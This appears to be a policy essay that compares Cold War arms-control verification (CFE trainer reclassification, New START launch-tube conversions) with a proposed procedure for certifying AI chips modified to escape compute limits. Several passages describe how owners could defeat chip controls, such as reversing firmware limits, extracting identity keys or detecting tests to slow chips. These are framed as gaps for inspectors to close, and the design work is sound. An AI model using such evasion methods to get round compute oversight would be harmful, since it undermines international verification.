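Eastern inspectors, who knew Soviet aircraft, began joining Western teams in 1993. The first to join an American team was Lieutenant Colonel Oldrich Lacina, a Czech officer, who went with it that April to inspect a Hungarian fighter regiment. According to Wallner, by November 1995, 165 Eastern guests had taken part in inspections led by NATO members.

NATO offered the Eastern states places on its teams mainly in the hope that they would lead fewer inspections of their own, rather than to gain expertise. Eastern states had been inspecting each other, which used up quota inspections that NATO wanted and sometimes spoiled its reduction inspections. In autumn 1993, a NATO team arrived in Trencin to confirm the destruction of 50 OT-64s and learned that Hungarian inspectors had already confirmed 44 of them nine days earlier. On several such occasions, the owner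 had already scrapped the remains.

Certified trainers did not have this problem, because a state that missed the certification could still look for them at their new base.

The parties' ability to inspect was very uneven. Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova carried out no inspections in the first three years, so although they had the right to check another state's certifications, in practice they could only read what others reported.

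### The end of the checks

The treaty's limits assumed two opposing groups of states, which made little sense once members of the Eastern group wanted to join NATO. Talks on adapting the treaty began in January 1997. *When the Past Meets the Future* (Zellner and Dunay, 1998) describes how the parties had agreed beforehand to replace much of the system of ceilings but leave the rules on information and verification unchanged.

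The parties signed the adapted treaty in Istanbul in November 1999. Its text, included in the summit documents published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE, 1999), still listed the protocols on reclassified aircraft and recategorized helicopters, so certification would have continued under it.

But the adapted treaty never entered into force. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine ratified it. NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as they understood it to have promised in Istanbul. The original treaty therefore remained in operation.

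On 14 July 2007, Russia announced that it would suspend its participation in the CFE Treaty after 150 days, and the suspension took effect on 12 December. Russia then stopped accepting inspections and sending yearly declarations. It provided consolidated figures in December 2010 as a gesture of goodwill, but the UK Ministry of Defence tables have none for later years. In November 2011, the United States and its allies stopped giving Russia data and accepting Russian inspectors, but they continued to apply the treaty with all the other parties.

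The suspension mattered more for helicopters than for trainers. Most of the listed trainers were versions of aircraft from the 1950s and 1960s, and few were probably still in Russian service by 2007. The Mi-8 helicopter remained in wide use, and other states could no longer look inside the ones in Russia.

Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023. NATO condemned it the same day and announced that its members in the treaty intended to suspend their participation for as long as necessary. Each state had to suspend separately. *Major instruments of European conventional arms control*, on the teaching site nonproliferation-elearning.eu, lists Greece, Poland, Portugal, Turkey, the United States and Russia's ally Belarus as having done so. The list may be incomplete, because NATO's announcement was meant to cover all its members in the treaty. None of these states has withdrawn, so the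 treaty formally still has 29 parties.

### New START and the tubes that no longer counted

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 to limit their long-range nuclear weapons, led to the kind of public dispute that is missing from the record of CFE certifications. From February 2018, each country could have at most 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, with no more than 700 deployed. As under the CFE Treaty, a country could remove a weapon from the count without destroying it, in this case by making a launcher unable to launch missiles or a bomber unable to use nuclear weapons.

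The United States used this route for part of its submarine force. The navy converted four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines. The official data in *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* show 336 submarine launchers in March 2012. U.S. government figures for March 2019 show 280, a fall of 56.

The navy apparently converted a tube by removing the gas generator, which pushes the missile out before its engine ignites, and bolting the cover shut. The tube stayed in the submarine at full size.

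The air force also converted B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. The work seems to have centered on the connection the aircraft uses to arm a nuclear weapon. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*, the force had 46 nuclear-capable B-52Hs after the conversions. Like a reclassified trainer, a converted B-52H kept flying, and the important difference from an unconverted aircraft was a small amount of internal equipment.

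### What Russia could not confirm

When New START's limits took effect in February 2018, Russia announced that it had met them but disputed some of the weapons conversions that the United States had counted toward meeting them. It said it could not confirm that all 56 converted submarine launch tubes and 41 converted B-52H bombers could no longer serve their nuclear role. Russia also sent the US Congress a letter about the matter, a step the Federation of American Scientists calls unprecedented.

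In March 2019, the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the number the treaty allowed. Counting the 97 disputed ones would have brought the total to 897, 12 percent over the limit.

Russia also objected that the United States did not count four silos it used for training at its missile bases. The treaty counted only "full-scale" training launchers, and the United States argued that a silo that could not launch a missile did not qualify. The United States probably had the better argument, but it had reported the same silos under an earlier treaty, so Russia could fairly ask what had changed. This part of the dispute was about a definition, and opening the silos could have done much to settle it.

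The dispute about the tubes was harder to settle because the two sides largely agreed on the facts. The United States apparently did not deny that it could reverse the conversions. It replied that New START did not require them to be irreversible, and that Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes remained unusable while the treaty lasted.

The treaty's text supported much of this reply. Its protocol let the owner of a submarine launcher choose any of several conversion procedures, such as making the tube too small for a missile or removing equipment needed for a launch. The negotiators had reportedly kept the rules simple partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversion under the previous treaty.

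But the protocol also required the owner to carry out the conversion so that the other party could confirm the result. If the procedure was ambiguous, the owner had to give a demonstration. The protocol had no provision for cases where the other party watched the demonstration and was still not convinced. Russia therefore had a weak case for demanding irreversible conversion, but a stronger one for complaining that nobody had asked for its agreement.

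### Who had to wait during the dispute

Under the CFE Treaty, an objection made within the deadline kept a trainer in the count until the parties resolved it, whereas under New START the United States stopped counting the disputed tubes and bombers while Russia was still objecting.

The American position meant that an unreasonable objection could not hold up reductions. It also left the United States with little incentive to change its procedure, because it already had the result it wanted. Under the CFE rule, the owner would have had to offer something, perhaps by filling part of each tube with concrete. (Concrete is heavy, so the navy would have had to allow for its effect on the submarine's buoyancy.)

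The stakes were also much higher than for a few hundred old two-seat aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that one submarine on patrol in 2017 probably carried 20 missiles with 88 warheads. At the same number of warheads per missile, 56 reopened tubes would have held about 246 warheads. The United States had enough missiles to fill them, having declared 239 non-deployed submarine missiles in March 2019. It also declared 1,365 deployed warheads, so adding 246 would have exceeded the treaty's separate limit of 1,550.

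As long as the treaty worked, reopening all the tubes and loading them in this way would have plainly violated at least one other limit, and each submarine would have needed work that inspectors had some chance of noticing. The United States could also have added warheads much more simply by putting more on missiles it had already deployed. Russia had more reason to worry about what the conversions might allow after the treaty ended.

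### From a promise of inspections to none

In 2017, the two governments considered a joint statement recording their disagreement, but they did not issue one. Vladimir Ermakov, a Russian arms control official, said in 2018 that Russia would discuss extending New START only once the United States fully complied with it again. Russia nevertheless agreed in early 2021 to extend the treaty by five years without any public settlement of the dispute, evidently because it valued the treaty more than it worried about the launch tubes.

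By then, the American reply was much less persuasive because inspections had stopped in March 2020 due to the pandemic. They never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no public sign that the two sides had settled the dispute.

Both governments' positions made sense only under certain conditions. A reversible conversion is acceptable if the other side can keep checking it, and in 2018 the United States could say that Russia had the right to do so. From 2020 Russia kept that right but carried out no inspections, later by its own choice. After February 2026 it no longer had the right, and nothing in the treaty prevented the United States from unbolting the covers.

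The same thing had happened more quietly under the CFE Treaty after 2007, when the Mi-8s stayed in service in Russia and the inspections stopped. Under both treaties, the conversion was a physical change that remained after the inspections ended, but the owner could undo it. An irreversible conversion would have kept its value without inspections, but it would have ruined a launch tube or an aircraft that the owner still wanted to use.

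## Which changes could take an AI chip out of coverage

No treaty limits AI chips yet, so no state has had to show that one of its chips should no longer count toward a limit. The closest existing definitions of a covered chip come from US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has revised several times since October 2022. These rules cover a chip if exporting it to certain countries requires a license. Researchers have also drafted international agreements with their own definitions.

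The CFE Treaty mostly counted weapons by type, while chip rules mostly depend on performance. An owner could therefore try to take a chip out of coverage by making it slower. But slowing a chip is a matter of degree, which disarming an aircraft mostly is not.

### How rules decide which chips count

The main US measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a data center chip from 2022 that many proposals use as a yardstick, performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts.

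Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. The US government added it in October 2023 because buyers could otherwise have wired together many small chips to match a restricted one. The H100 has 814 square millimeters of silicon and a performance density of about 19.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the thresholds for two tiers of chips. The upper tier covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2.

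Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. This is a test of purpose, like the treaty's rule for specialized attack helicopters, so a gaming chip can be exempt when a data center chip with the same performance is covered.

Two other measures describe how data moves. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads and writes its working memory, and interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips and the rest of the computer. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review an application to export a chip to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip is still covered, but the exporter has a better chance of getting a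 license. Exporters must also report interconnect bandwidth, although the rule sets no limit on it.

The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require states to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared and monitored facility. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, have fast network links between them, or are working together on a task. A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory. Scher and colleagues think there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so the draft does not rely on that distinction.

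### What would correspond to sights and wiring

Most of a trainer aircraft's weapon equipment was separate from the equipment it needed to fly, but an AI chip uses almost all the same parts for dangerous and harmless work. Its circuits multiply the same kinds of numbers whether it is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather.

An AI chip's closest equivalent to a weapon system is probably its circuits for multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. AI models spend most of their computation on this, and Scher and colleagues list such circuits among the features that distinguish current AI chips from others. Without them, an H100 would still have its ordinary arithmetic units, which perform about 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Its TPP would be about 2,140 and its density about 2.6, a combination below every US threshold. The chip could still do some scientific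 work and, more slowly, run AI. This conversion is hypothetical, and nobody seems to offer it.

Slowing the links between chips is another possible change. This would hurt large-scale training more than most other uses, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while one chip can do many smaller jobs alone. An owner cannot stop the exchange entirely, because every chip needs some connection to receive data. Under the current US thresholds, slower links would not take a chip out of coverage, because the thresholds do not depend on links.

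Memory is harder to treat as a removable part. In the most powerful AI chips, it sits in the same sealed package as the processor, and the chip is useless without it.

### Three ways to limit a chip

| | Removing or cutting parts | Disabling circuits at manufacture | Limits in firmware or software |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | A technician removes a connector or cuts a connection | The manufacturer blows microscopic fuses that switch off links or processing units | Code makes the chip run slowly or refuse some work |
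| How to check it | Look at the board, X-ray the package and test the speed | Test the speed and study the manufacturer's design | Verify which code is running and test the speed repeatedly |
| How permanent it is | Repairable on the board, much less so inside the package | Permanent if the fuse itself cuts off the circuit | Only as permanent as the protection of the code |
| Nearest treaty counterpart | Removing weapon parts from a trainer | Building a helicopter without guided weapons | None, because the protocols required removal |

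Physical removal is the easiest change for an outsider to understand, since an inspector can see that a connector is missing. But a connector is one of the easier parts to replace. Workshops in China have reportedly rebuilt gaming cards with twice their original memory, so skilled technicians can make substantial changes to a circuit board after sale. Cuts inside the package are much harder to repair, but also harder to see and more likely to ruin the chip.

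Manufacturers routinely disable circuits. The full H100 design has 144 processing blocks, but Nvidia sells the chip with 132 active, partly so that it can use silicon with a few defects. The disabled blocks remain in place, and an inspector looking at the chip would see nothing unusual. Someone would have to establish from the design whether a blown fuse physically cuts off the circuit or only records a setting that the firmware applies, in which case changed firmware could turn the circuit back on.

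Disabling circuits also lowers performance density, because TPP falls while the silicon area stays the same. A large chip with half its circuits switched off can pass a density test that a smaller chip with the same speed would fail. That result is reasonable if the circuits are permanently disabled, but misleading if they can be switched on again.

Firmware is code stored in a device to control its hardware. Limits set in firmware are cheap, and a manufacturer could add them to chips it has already sold. But they are the easiest limits to undo, because all of the hardware still works. In 2021 Nvidia began selling consumer graphics cards with a limit on how fast they could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and users had defeated the limit by 2022.

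That limit had to withstand hobbyists and mining companies, but one in an international agreement might have to withstand a government that has the chip in its possession and years to work on it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring that could resist capable states acting covertly. They also note that owners could avoid some controls by not updating their firmware.

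A speed test alone cannot distinguish between the three methods. If a chip runs at 15 percent of its original speed, the missing 85 percent may be physically gone, or the owner may be able to restore it with a password.

The original 2022 US rule accounted for this problem by covering a chip if its links reached a certain speed or could be programmed to reach it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 text bases TPP on the highest theoretically possible speed, which suggests that a removable software limit should not lower TPP. But under the same text, that speed is assumed to be the highest one the manufacturer advertises, and a manufacturer could advertise the limited speed.

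Proposals for international agreements mostly use such limits to control chips that stay under monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Five would restrict the links between chips, four include remote shutdown, and three include firmware that needs a periodically renewed license. Only two would limit a chip's speed or the precision of its numbers. The comparison lists all of these as ways to stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules. A weak limit is much riskier as grounds for ending checks than it is at a monitored facility, where inspectors can come back to check it.

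### Nvidia's export chips

The versions that Nvidia made for China are the best evidence of what limited chips can still do. The table compares them with the chips they were based on, using the versions with the fastest links and the original 96-gigabyte H20.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links between chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
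| A800, for China | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800, for China | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both high processing performance and links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia therefore slowed the links in the A800 and left its peak AI performance unchanged. Nvidia said at the time that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

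The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, chips that met the 2022 limit by having slower links. The main training run and later refinements took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly eight weeks on the whole cluster. Scher and colleagues put the total at 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the amount above which their agreement would ban training.

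The slower links made training less efficient but came nowhere near preventing it. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for managing communication and designed the model so that each piece of text needed data from only a few servers. With H100s, they could probably have trained a similar model faster or with less effort.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the 2022 criteria and brought the A800 and H800 under coverage. Nvidia then made the H20, which restored the fast links but cut processing performance. Its total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 was just below the threshold of 2,400, and its performance density of 2.9 was below the alternative threshold of 3.2.

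This cut was much deeper. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, which makes it a poor choice for training large models. But a trained model writes its answers one small piece of text at a time, and its speed often depends on how quickly the chip can read the model from memory. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it can match or beat the H100 at some text generation.

How weak the H20 looks therefore depends on the measure. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, describes the H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory, as six times more powerful than the H20. That is roughly right for TPP, but the H200's memory bandwidth is only a fifth higher than the H20's. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licenses for the H20 as well, because of its memory bandwidth and links, but it agreed that summer to let sales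 resume.

Each time, Nvidia reduced the feature that the rule measured and kept as much as it could of the rest. This was lawful and predictable. A state reclassifying a trainer aircraft could not do this as easily, because the protocol required it to remove every listed part of the weapon system. A comparable rule for chips would have to limit processing performance, memory and links together, and the resulting chip might not be worth keeping.

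### Built weaker or modified later

Nvidia built and sold these export chips as separate products, so none of them went through anything like reclassification. They resembled helicopters that left the factory without guided weapons rather than trainer aircraft that their owners disarmed later.

Who modifies a chip matters for verification. A manufacturer can limit every chip on a production line in the same way, and it has the design documents and test equipment to show what it did. The owner of 1,000 used H100s may have neither. It would have to modify each chip separately, and some might end up faster than others. It would also know what it had removed and might keep the means to restore it.

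There seems to be no public case of an owner modifying a covered AI chip after sale in a way that removed it from a rule's coverage. The January 2026 rule calls for exporters to explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, but it sets no procedure for releasing a modified chip from coverage.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, broken, defective and surplus chips would continue to count as working chips until the agreement's technical body had certified their destruction, and owners could not salvage parts without permission. Presumably, an H100 with most of its circuits disabled would still count in full. This avoids the problem of hidden or reversible changes, but an owner with a harmless use for a weaker chip would gain nothing by weakening it.

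A manufacturer could make later conversion easier by building spare fuses into each chip and blowing them when an owner asked. The change would be as permanent as one made at the factory but, like reclassification, could be made after the chip was sold. This would only help with future chips, and other states would have to trust or examine the manufacturer's design.

### Why weak chips add up

Even a hundred disarmed trainer aircraft cannot drop a bomb in the normal way, but weaker chips can work together. Seven H20s have slightly more total processing performance than one H100, and much more memory.

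Seven H20s can substitute for one H100, but they draw about four times as much power, take up more space and lose some time coordinating their work. These drawbacks may discourage a company, but a government that badly wanted the computing power could accept them.

Suppose a state modified 1,000 H100s so that their TPP fell to the level of an H20, and an agreement then stopped counting them. Together they would still have the TPP of about 150 H100s. Scher and colleagues, who propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, the modified chips would reach it in about 11 weeks.

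The problem also grows with time, because better algorithms let the same chip do more, whereas research elsewhere does not make a trainer aircraft without a bomb-release panel more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given AI capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, algorithms would make up for the difference between an H100 and an H20 in about 21 months.

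Exempting weaker hardware is awkward, as gaming chips show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* notes that 100 high-end gaming chips have the computing power of 33 H100s. Inspectors verifying the use of a few dozen AI chips would therefore also have to make sure that nobody was secretly assembling 100 gaming chips, which are ordinary consumer products. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, so their fairly optimistic view of monitoring declared facilities does not settle this problem.

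Adding up the chips in a cluster works better than judging each one separately. Under the definition that Scher and colleagues propose, a cluster would exceed the limit on processing performance with 107 H20s but the limit on memory with only 14, because each chip has 96 gigabytes and the limit is 1,280. Reducing only the chip's speed would therefore do little to keep a cluster out of coverage. The draft also forbids states from splitting up a covered cluster to escape the rules.

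US policy has also begun to count chips' combined performance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a November 2026 rule on data centers that serve companies based in China and certain other countries. Exporters need a license if they know that covered chips will go to a data center providing such companies with a total TPP above 12,000,000, equal to about 758 H100s. Linked data centers count together. The rule is meant to stop customers from avoiding export limits by using chips remotely in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). But the license requirement applies only to chips already covered individually, so a data center built entirely from weaker chips would apparently not trigger it.

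The treaty has a cap of 550 trainers per state. A similar cap on modified chips would have to limit their combined performance, because the computing power of 550 chips could vary widely. The January 2026 rule sets a loose cap of this kind. For each chip model, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of the TPP the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. If the chip is popular, the limit could still allow a very large amount of computing power to be exported.

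An agreement could also count a modified chip as a fraction of the original, whereas the CFE Treaty either counted an aircraft or did not. An H100 permanently reduced to the TPP of an H20 might count as 0.15 of an H100 for processing performance, but in full for memory. The owner would gain something by weakening the chip, and a large collection of such chips would still show up in the total.

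## A certification procedure for modified chips

No international agreement limiting AI chips was in force in early December 2026. The United States and China have started to discuss AI but have announced nothing about limits on chips. In September they agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). That month their leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

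Other recent measures restrict who may obtain the technology but don't limit how much of it a state may own. Ten countries, not including China, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes it as an effort against unauthorized transfer or misuse. The US rule that Johnson (2026) covers in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* is a national export control.

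### What existing proposals say about registers and inspections

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, drafted an agreement that would give each state 120 days to register its covered clusters with the technical body. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and serial numbers or other identifiers, and the state would update it every 90 days. Before moving any chips, a state would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

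An earlier report from the same institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), comes closer to certification. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors check a random sample of registered chips. They would also exclude hardware from further monitoring if it could not support a large training run. Another of their mechanisms is to modify chips after manufacture so that they are useful only for inference, or running a finished model. This would involve firmware updates, better chip security and probably operating licenses, and they expect it to work only on chips hardened at the factory. They also warn that engineers could probably adapt many of today's inference chips for training.

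In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggest tracing random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort.

No published proposal seems to set out how a state would present modified chips, how other states would test them and when the chips would stop being counted. The procedure below therefore adapts the CFE Treaty's steps and adds parts of published proposals where they fit.

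### A list of models and methods

The treaty had a closed list of seven trainer models and let the owner choose how to disarm them. A chip agreement would have to list each model together with an approved modification, because the method largely determines whether the change will last. The list might include an H100 whose matrix circuits have been cut off by fuses, but not an H100 slowed by firmware.

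The trainer list could be final because nobody was designing new versions of the MiG-15. New AI chips come out constantly, so the parties would need a way to add to a chip list. Under the draft agreement, the technical body proposes changes to definitions, and any member of an Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, can veto them. The same process would suit additions to the chip list. Vetoing an addition would do less harm than objecting to a finished lot, because no owner would have modified its chips yet.

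The treaty's negotiators listed only old aircraft of limited combat value. Older chips would also be safer candidates for certification, since certifying one by mistake would release less computing power, but their owners would have the least reason to pay for a modification.

### A reference package that includes real chips

Under the treaty, owners described their own aircraft. Most chip owners could not describe their chips in the same way, because the manufacturer has the design. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. If China presented modified H100s for certification, Nvidia, an American company, would have to supply the diagrams, and American inspectors might understand the chips better than their Chinese owners did. If the United States presented them, Chinese inspectors would have to rely on a document from the American side.

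The package would need a diagram of the disabled circuits, X-ray images, the approved firmware, and test results from before and after the modification. It should also include chips, perhaps 50 modified and 50 unmodified, which the other states would pick from the owner's stock. Before the first certification, the other states' engineers could then spend several months trying to reverse the modification, a test that the CFE Treaty did not include.

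The engineers would have a fair chance of defeating the modification. Baker and colleagues describe the record of hardware security features as mixed at best. In one of their examples, a graduate student used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification. A modification might still fail after resisting expert attack for six months, but any that failed in a week should not be on the list.

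Both the United States and China own Nvidia chips, so a state that found a way to restore modified ones might keep it secret and use it on its own stock. The treaty had no equivalent problem, because NATO's air forces generally did not fly the listed trainers and had nothing to gain by hiding a way to rearm them. The state would have to consider that the other side might have found the same method, but this is a weak safeguard. Independent laboratories that publish their results would be a better one.

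### Notice and proof of identity

The treaty's 15-day advance notice could carry over almost unchanged, since it is close to the 14 days that the draft agreement requires before a transfer. A list of 10,000 serial numbers is a small file, and other states could compare it with the register automatically.

The numbers on chips would be less reliable than those on aircraft. The treaty required recategorized helicopters to have their numbers stamped into a main structural member, whereas a chip's number may be on a label.

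| Identifier | How inspectors would check it | How an owner might fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Number printed on the module | Read it | Print another label |
| Number stored in the chip | Have the chip report it | Change the firmware that reports it |
| Secret key inside the chip | Send a random message and check the chip's digital signature | Extract the key and copy it to another device |
| Tiny physical differences between chips | Measure them and compare with an earlier record | Reproduce the differences, which would be much harder |

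A secret key is probably the most practical of these. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 already has one, but it is unclear how well the chip protects it. They worry that someone who extracted the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. At a certification, an extracted key would also let one chip pass as another. When an owner first registers its chips, inspectors could also make a physical record of a random sample, so that the owner would have to defeat two different checks.

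Without a reliable way to identify individual chips, an owner of 10,000 chips could modify 1,000 and present those 1,000 ten times. Inspectors could prevent this within a single lot by having the owner bring all 10,000 to one room and sealing the room until the inspection was finished. But they would need to identify individual chips to prevent it across several lots, or to recognize a chip years later.

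Someone also has to keep the register. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, with possible AI equivalents. It rates itemized hardware inventories as hardly feasible at present because no central body exists that could demand them. The CFE Treaty suggests that this obstacle is smaller than it looks, at least between governments, because the treaty had no central inspectorate and states sent their notices and declarations directly to each other.

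### A performance test that owners could not refuse

Inspectors at an airfield could see that a weapon panel was missing, but a chip with disabled circuits usually looks the same as before, so inspectors would have to run it. They would put it in a server they had brought and load their own software. They would then measure how fast it multiplied matrices at each numerical precision, how fast it read its memory, and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Finally, they would compare the results with the reference package.

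Inspectors would need their own server because the owner's could slow the chips down during the test. Firmware inside the chip could do the same if it detected the test program. Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests this way until 2015. Installing the approved firmware first and varying the test program would make this harder but not impossible.

Because a speed test cannot show whether the change is permanent, inspectors should also take a few chips to a laboratory, open them and compare the circuits with those of the reference chips. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend scanning every device that would monitor data centers and taking apart a random sample for a more thorough check. Opening the chips would ruin them, but the owner wanted them out of the count anyway and could be paid for them.

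The treaty's nearest equivalent to a performance test was the right to ask a helicopter's owner to switch on its weapon component, and the owner could refuse. For chips, the test would have to be compulsory, and any lot whose owner refused would stay in the count. The treaty probably allowed refusal for reasons of safety and secrecy, which hardly apply to chips because a speed test endangers nobody and the owner can erase its data beforehand.

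Inspectors would also need a different equipment list. The CFE list covered flashlights and tape measures, and the owner could reject anything else. If a chip agreement copied that rule without adding test servers, software and X-ray machines to the list, an owner could accept the inspection and still prevent the test.

### How many chips to test

Inspectors could not test every chip in a large lot thoroughly, so they would have to choose a random sample. Suppose an owner presents 10,000 chips and has secretly left *k* of them unmodified. If inspectors test *n* chips, the probability of finding at least one of the unmodified ones is approximately

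1 − (1 − *n*/10,000)ᵏ.

The table shows how large the sample must be for a 95 percent chance.

| Unmodified chips among 10,000 | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 17 | about 1,610 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The third row matters because 17 H100s are just enough to exceed the draft agreement's limit of 16 for an unmonitored cluster.

If a server could test eight chips in half an hour, it would need 18.5 hours to test a sample of 294 chips. A sample of 2,590 would take one server 162 hours, but nine servers could finish in 18. Either sample would therefore fit into a visit of two or three days, and the smaller one would require very little equipment.

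All these figures assume that the test never misses an unmodified chip. If it missed half of them at random, inspectors would need about 590 tests instead of 294 to have the same chance of finding at least one of 100 unmodified chips, which would still be practical. But if the owner had found a way to make every unmodified chip run slowly during the test, inspectors would find none of them even by testing all 10,000 chips.

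The inspectors would also have to choose individual chips at random, even though H100s are commonly installed eight to a server and testing whole servers would be more convenient. If inspectors chose whole servers, an owner could put all 100 unmodified chips into 13 of its 1,250 servers. Inspectors would then need to test about 257 servers, or some 2,050 chips, for a 95 percent chance of finding an unmodified chip.

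Spreading the unmodified chips across several lots would not help the owner. If the owner hid ten in each of ten lots and inspectors tested 294 chips from each lot, the inspectors would again have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 100.

Honest mistakes would complicate inspections. If the modification failed on one chip in 1,000, an honest owner's lot would contain ten chips that still ran at full speed, and inspectors who sampled 294 chips would find at least one of them about a quarter of the time. The owner should therefore have to test every chip before sending the notice. If inspectors then found a full-speed chip, they could test a larger sample before anyone made an accusation.

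Testing 2,590 chips to find ten would probably not be worthwhile, because the draft would let anyone keep more than ten H100s without monitoring. A secret method of restoring the whole lot would give the owner a thousand times as much extra computing power as ten overlooked chips. After testing a few hundred chips, inspectors would do better to spend their remaining time checking whether the modification could be reversed.

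### The objection period

The treaty's rule that silence meant acceptance after 30 days could also apply to chips, with a longer period if laboratories needed more time to open and examine their samples. An objecting state should have to name the chips or the test result it doubted. The CFE Treaty did not require this, but a performance test would give states figures to dispute. A neutral laboratory could then repeat the disputed test. Harack and colleagues envisage running confidential computations in a data center that both sides have verified, and such a data center might also host these tests.

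Disputed chips should stay in the count, as disputed trainers did. This would burden a chip owner less than it burdened an air force. An air force near its ceiling might have had to destroy other aircraft, whereas under the draft agreement a counted chip could keep doing permitted work in a monitored facility. The United States followed the opposite rule when it stopped counting launch tubes while Russia still objected. That rule would be riskier for chips because the owner could sell them during the dispute.

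### Checks after certification

Later checks would matter even more for chips than for trainers, because someone might discover a way to reverse the modification years after certification. They would also be harder to arrange, because once chips left the count, their owner could move them from the monitored facilities to a place inspectors had no routine reason to visit. The CFE Treaty had a similar gap for bases that held only certified aircraft.

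The draft agreement's challenge inspections would not close this gap. They require credible information about dangerous activities, and no country would have to accept more than 20 a year. The Executive Council would also have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could apparently each block an inspection on their own territory.

A better solution would be to keep modified chips on the register, much as the treaty kept certified trainers in the yearly declarations, and let inspectors test a random sample every year wherever the chips were. If a state had restored 1 percent of its modified chips, about 300 tests would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The number of tests would be almost the same for 50,000 modified chips as for five million, although visiting 300 scattered locations would be much more work than testing 300 chips in one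 room.

The agreement should also say what happens to modified chips if a state leaves. Under the draft, a withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. If modified chips were no longer covered, the state could keep them and start restoring them the day after it left, so the withdrawal clause would have to name them explicitly.

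### Trade secrets

Manufacturers may not want to reveal which fuses disable which circuits, and owners may not want foreign inspectors near their data. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

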